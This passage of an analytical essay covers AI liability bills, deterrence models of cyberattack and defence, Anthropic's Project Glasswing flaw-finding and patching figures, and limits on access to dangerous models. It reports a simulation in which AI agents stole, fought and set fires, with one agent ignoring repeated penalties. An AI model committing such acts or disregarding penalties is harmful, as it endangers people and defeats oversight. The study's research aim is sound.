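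Slabe's proposal avoids the problem of intent by requiring prosecutors to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's system. The company, which has most of the evidence, would then have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. Those precautions would have to cover harm that the system helps people do as well as harm that an agent causes by itself, so the offence could apply to a company that ignored obvious misuse. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because it would convict careful companies along with careless ones.

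Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters for misuse because the victim of an AI-assisted fraud is usually not the AI company's customer.

It is unclear whether these bills will pass. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Yet Bessent told a House committee in September that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Uren, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, 2026).

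Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and a companion bill would set back American AI and the economy. The International Center for Law & Economics prefers general principles of property and contract law, and quotes a legal scholar who argues that rules written for one technology protect established companies and discourage experiments. That worry is reasonable for detailed rules, but it applies less to a duty of reasonable care, which is one of the law's oldest general principles.

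A more practical problem is that a company can pass a reasonable-care test by keeping good records, without taking more care. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision about safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be a good defence. Keeping these records could make companies think harder before they run a test, or it could only help their lawyers defend them afterwards.

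Liability also works poorly for open-weight models, because the developer can take real precautions only before release. A small developer may be unable to pay for serious damage, and an American court may have no practical way to collect from a Chinese developer. The rules would therefore fall most heavily on the companies that can already stop misuse and sometimes do.

### Penalties for the agent

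Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI crime'*, argue that a penalty could also deter the AI agent itself. They think an AI agent can't deserve blame but would respond to penalties if it counted them as costs, much like the offender in Becker's model. Whether it does so depends on how it is built. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin simulated a town of AI agents that could steal, fight and set fires. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 penalties and kept offending, and the median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Among the other agents, better proof of guilt was associated with less crime. The result comes from one model, and the worst offender's prompt had encouraged its behaviour, so it doesn't refute Nerantzi and Sartor. But it suggests that an agent will ignore penalties if its instructions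 push it towards crime, in which case the penalty has to reach the person who wrote them. When the simulation's rules instead blocked harmful actions before they took effect, no crimes occurred in any run.

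## Making attacks fail, and offenders whom punishment does not reach

Unlike the rules of the simulated town, real defences can't block every attack, but deterrence by denial still works if attacks fail often enough that attackers stop expecting a profit.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, give a simple model of the attacker's payoff. If an attack costs c, succeeds with probability s and brings in b, the attacker expects to gain s·b − c. The attack therefore pays only when

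s > c/b

This is Becker's condition with no penalty. Suppose a break-in is worth $20,000 to an attacker, and better defences cut its chance of success from 12% to 6%.

| Cost of one attack | Success rate needed to break even | Average profit at 12% | Average profit at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10% | $400 | −$800 |
| $200 | 1% | $2,200 | $1,000 |
| $20 | 0.1% | $2,380 | $1,180 |
| $0.05 | 0.00025% | $2,399.95 | $1,199.95 |

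The better defences deter the attacker only when an attack costs $2,000. At $20, defenders would have to stop at least 99.9% of attacks to deter the attacker. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the same condition, under which the share of attacks that defenders must block approaches 100% as the cost of an attack approaches zero.

Defences that don't deter anyone still reduce harm. Here they halve the average loss per attack, so a thousand attacks take $1.2 million instead of $2.4 million. Attackers could make up the difference by attacking twice as often, if they can find enough targets. Cheaper attacks make more targets profitable. At a 10% success rate, a $2,000 attack is profitable only against targets worth more than $20,000, while a $20 attack is profitable against any target worth more than $200. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must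 Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that AI agents will go after niche systems that attackers used to ignore because each one took too much work.

Defence can still deter cheap attacks if attackers lose something scarce when they fail. Suppose a successful attack earns $20,000, and each attempt costs $20 and requires a stolen login worth $1,500. The attacker can reuse the login after a success, but the company cancels it after a failure. At a 12% success rate, the attacker makes an average of $1,060 per attempt, but at 6% the attacker loses an average of $230. The risk of arrest has the same effect if failed attempts leave evidence for the police. Defenders therefore benefit from cancelling logins, freezing accounts and reporting attempts, as well as from making more attacks fail.

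Guo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defenders, who stop paying for protection when it costs more than it saves. They expect AI to help attackers before it helps defenders. Attacks could then succeed more often even if both sides spend more, and some defenders might give up. The model can't establish this because it includes no measurements of how much each side's spending affects its success.

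### A defender who moves first

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask how much defence it takes to make an attacker stop trying. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender first pays for two capabilities:

- The discovery rate, m, is how fast the defender finds and fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it.
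- The repair rate, μ, is how fast the defender ends a break-in once it has happened.

The attacker then decides how hard to search for the flaw. Each unit of search effort costs k and adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds flaws. With *a* units of effort, the attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). A successful break-in lasts 1/μ on average and earns the attacker v per unit of time.

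The first bit of searching is the most valuable, and it earns v·r/(m·μ) per unit of effort. If that is no more than k, the attacker does best not to search at all. Deterrence therefore requires

m·μ ≥ v·r/k

Halving the attacker's search cost doubles the product the defender needs. As the cost approaches zero, that product rises without limit, so no finite defence deters an attacker who searches for free.

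The defender can reach the threshold by improving either rate, but improving both is usually cheapest. Unless one rate is already high enough, the total cost is lowest when the defender has capability of equal value in each, with existing capability valued at the price of buying more. Suppose both rates cost the same to improve and their product must reach a threshold of 4. The defender then needs rates of 2 and 2. If searching becomes a hundred times cheaper, the threshold rises to 400 and the required rates rise to 20 and 20. The defender needs ten times as much of each capability, which is expensive but much less than a hundredfold increase.

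Deterrence may be possible and still not be worth its price. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's experiments, the best choice changes as attacks get cheaper:

| Attacker's search cost | Defender's best choice | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Spend nothing extra | 0% |
| 0.6 | Buy just enough of both rates to deter | 0% |
| 0.25 | Improve both rates but accept some break-ins | 58% |
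| 0.125 | Improve only the repair rate | 73% |

At the lowest cost, the defender stops trying to deter attacks and concentrates on ending break-ins quickly. Compared with a defender who can pay only for discovery, this cuts the average time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the combined cost of defence and damage from 6.57 to 4.10.

Several assumptions carry these results:

- The attacker knows how good the defence is. One who underestimates it will attack anyway.
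- The attacker's gain and the defender's loss both grow with the length of the break-in. That fits spying, but a thief can empty an account in minutes, and a single catastrophic act may be over before any repair begins.
- Repairs work, and later updates don't undo them.
- The attacker faces no penalty and cares only about the average payoff.
- The numbers in the experiments are illustrative, so they show how the best choice changes but not what a real company should spend.

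The model also assumes that a dollar of defence buys the same protection however attackers respond. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that it buys less as attackers use AI to adapt. Defenders who protect many systems can offset this by combining warning signs from all of them. In that paper's model, fully combining these signs cancels the advantage attackers get from having more systems to attack.

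### Flaws are easier to find than to fix

AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older model.

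Fixing flaws is going much more slowly, particularly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws that its models have found in such software. By 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
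| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without any outside check. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write patches. Companies fix their own code faster. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

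*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes because it uses Anthropic's public ledger rather than the company's total of 629. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it partly justified, but noted that outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products.

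The curl result is good evidence that AI reports can waste maintainers' time. The low number of exploited flaws is harder to interpret. The flaws may be of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them before attackers could exploit them, which was the project's purpose.

People can also waste maintainers' time deliberately. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a language model can write a plausible but false report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to reject it. It also cites research which found that hiding new flaws inside supposed fixes costs about a thousandth as much as defending against the attack.

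#### The wait between a patch and its use

A patch protects nobody until people install it, and publishing it can help attackers find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks. According to Surnow's CSIS analysis, *Who Pays?*, the time from a flaw's publication to its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to install a fix. On those figures, a typical hospital would be exposed for about 15 months.

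Installing patches is slow partly because defenders have to test them first, since a faulty patch may shut down a hospital system. An attacker whose program fails can try again. AI may also lead attackers and defenders to different flaws. If a piece of software has 1,000 flaws and its developers fix a random 900, an attacker who independently finds ten of the original 1,000 has about a 65% chance that at least one still works.

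Guo and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as AI helps them write safer software and check it before release. Majumdar and Chavan's mathematics supports this for software that stops changing. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding each remaining flaw, and fixes are permanent. After 991 rounds, there is at least a 95% chance that no flaws remain. But developers keep adding features, which can introduce new flaws.

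The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Judging by the patching figures, attackers currently have the advantage wherever fixes depend on volunteers or old equipment. Large companies that control their own code are in a much better position.

#### Who pays for defence

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an IBM study in which organisations that used security AI extensively saved more than $2 million per breach on average. Those organisations may already have had better security staff, so AI may not account for all of the savings. The same paper warns that poorly funded bodies with old systems face stronger attackers but can't use AI defences.

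Surnow expects small and foreign companies to suffer most. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos at first and about 200 later, most of them large multinationals. Smaller companies may also lack the money and staff to use such a model.

The people who could prevent an attack often don't pay for its damage. Surnow notes that the law usually holds the attacked company responsible for its customers' losses, but it is unclear when the maker of faulty software has to pay. Volunteer maintainers have even less financial reason to drop other work and write a patch. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for its models to help secure open-source projects. The credits could pay for AI to write and test patches, but they don't directly give maintainers time to review those patches, which is what maintainers lack most.

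### What stops each kind of offender

Defence and punishment affect people differently, depending on what they want and what they could lose.

| Offender | What is most likely to stop them | What does little |
|---|---|---|
| Profit seekers | Blocked payments, frequent failures, arrest in cooperating countries | Making long sentences longer |
| Thrill seekers and minors | Early warnings, a small risk of arrest, a little extra cost or trouble | Fines they can't pay |
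| Sheltered contractors | Loss of servers and customers, risk of arrest abroad | Criminal charges if they never travel |
| States | Well-defended targets, retaliation for the most serious attacks | Arrest warrants, small financial losses |
| People who want mass harm and accept death or capture | Lack of means, discovery before they act | Any punishment afterwards |

The evidence is strongest for profit seekers, and comes from the closing of spammers' merchant accounts and the fall in ransom payments. For minors, it comes mainly from adverts aimed at young British customers of booters.

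Contractors and states are harder to stop. A state can keep paying for failed attacks, so better defence limits what the state steals but doesn't necessarily reduce how often it tries. The state may still respond to a credible threat of retaliation, because it has territory, trade and officials to protect.

Some offenders belong in more than one row. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, as Surnow recounts. Their state shields them from arrest, but it wants the money, so stopping them from cashing out would hurt the state as it would hurt any thief.

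These differences in motive matter more because AI reduces differences in skill. A teenager and a spy may soon be able to rent much the same AI agent. Defenders could then no longer assume that only organisations with a lot to lose can carry out the worst attacks.

Punishment can't deter someone who accepts death or capture, so defenders have to stop them from getting the means, make the attack fail, or find them before they attack.

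### When one success is too many

If deterrence stops 90% of fake invoices, companies lose about 90% less and can absorb the rest, but that success rate is too low when a single attack could kill a million people.

Suppose one in a million people with access to a dangerous capability would use it successfully for mass killing in a given year. If they act independently, the formula Stigler used for convictions also gives the chance of at least one such attack. The last column is for the case where punishment deters nine out of ten would-be attackers.

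| People with access | Chance of an attack in a year | Chance if nine in ten would-be attackers are deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 63% |

When access grows from 1,000 people to 10 million, an attack becomes likely even if punishment deters almost everyone. Deterring nine in ten potential attackers is also an optimistic assumption, because the people most willing to commit mass murder are among the least likely to fear prison. And society can't learn from repeated failures, as banks did with spam, if the first failure is a catastrophe.

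The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and access to an AI model isn't the same as the ability to kill. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave no significant benefit to novices doing the physical work of virology. Security experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established controls, such as monitoring AI agents and limiting their permissions, can manage most of the danger from hacking, though they were mainly discussing AI agents that act on their own. The calculation matters most for biological weapons, because a virus may keep spreading after investigators identify whoever released it, whereas operators can repair a hacked network.

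### Keeping dangerous models from most people

Limiting access is one of the few options left for dealing with people whom punishment can't deter. In the example, cutting the number of people with access from 10 million to 1,000 reduces the chance of an attack from near certainty to 0.1%, provided the 1,000 are no more dangerous than everyone else.

Anthropic applied this reasoning to hacking when it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company said in May that neither it nor any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Giving the model to defenders first would let them fix important software before almost anyone could attack it cheaply.

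The main objection is that comparable models soon spread. Anthropic itself expected many companies to have equally capable models before long. Surnow mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite the restrictions, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Schneier (2026) goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The AI Security Institute, however, found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. The two claims are compatible, because a model can be better at carrying out attacks without being better at finding flaws.

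Even a temporary restriction can be useful. In the example, if 100,000 people would otherwise have access, a six-month delay avoids about a 5% chance of catastrophe. The risk returns when the delay ends unless governments or companies have used the time to improve their defences, which for software means installing patches. Firefox's users benefited from Mozilla's 271 fixes, but the 4,458 reported open-source flaws without a known patch in November would have been just as useful to an attacker with a later model.

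Restrictions also leave out defenders. Surnow reports that prominent security researchers complain that safeguards make Anthropic's public models almost useless for their work. One compromise is to share a model's findings without sharing the model. SecurityWeek describes how Anthropic's code-scanning service uses Mythos 5, a later model, to examine customers' code and suggest fixes, which a person has to approve. Anthropic has to make sure that customers own the code, because an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's software.

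A similar service is harder to design for biology, because a researcher may need the dangerous knowledge itself and the human body can't be patched as software can. The case for restricting access is therefore strongest in biology, even if the restriction lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model.
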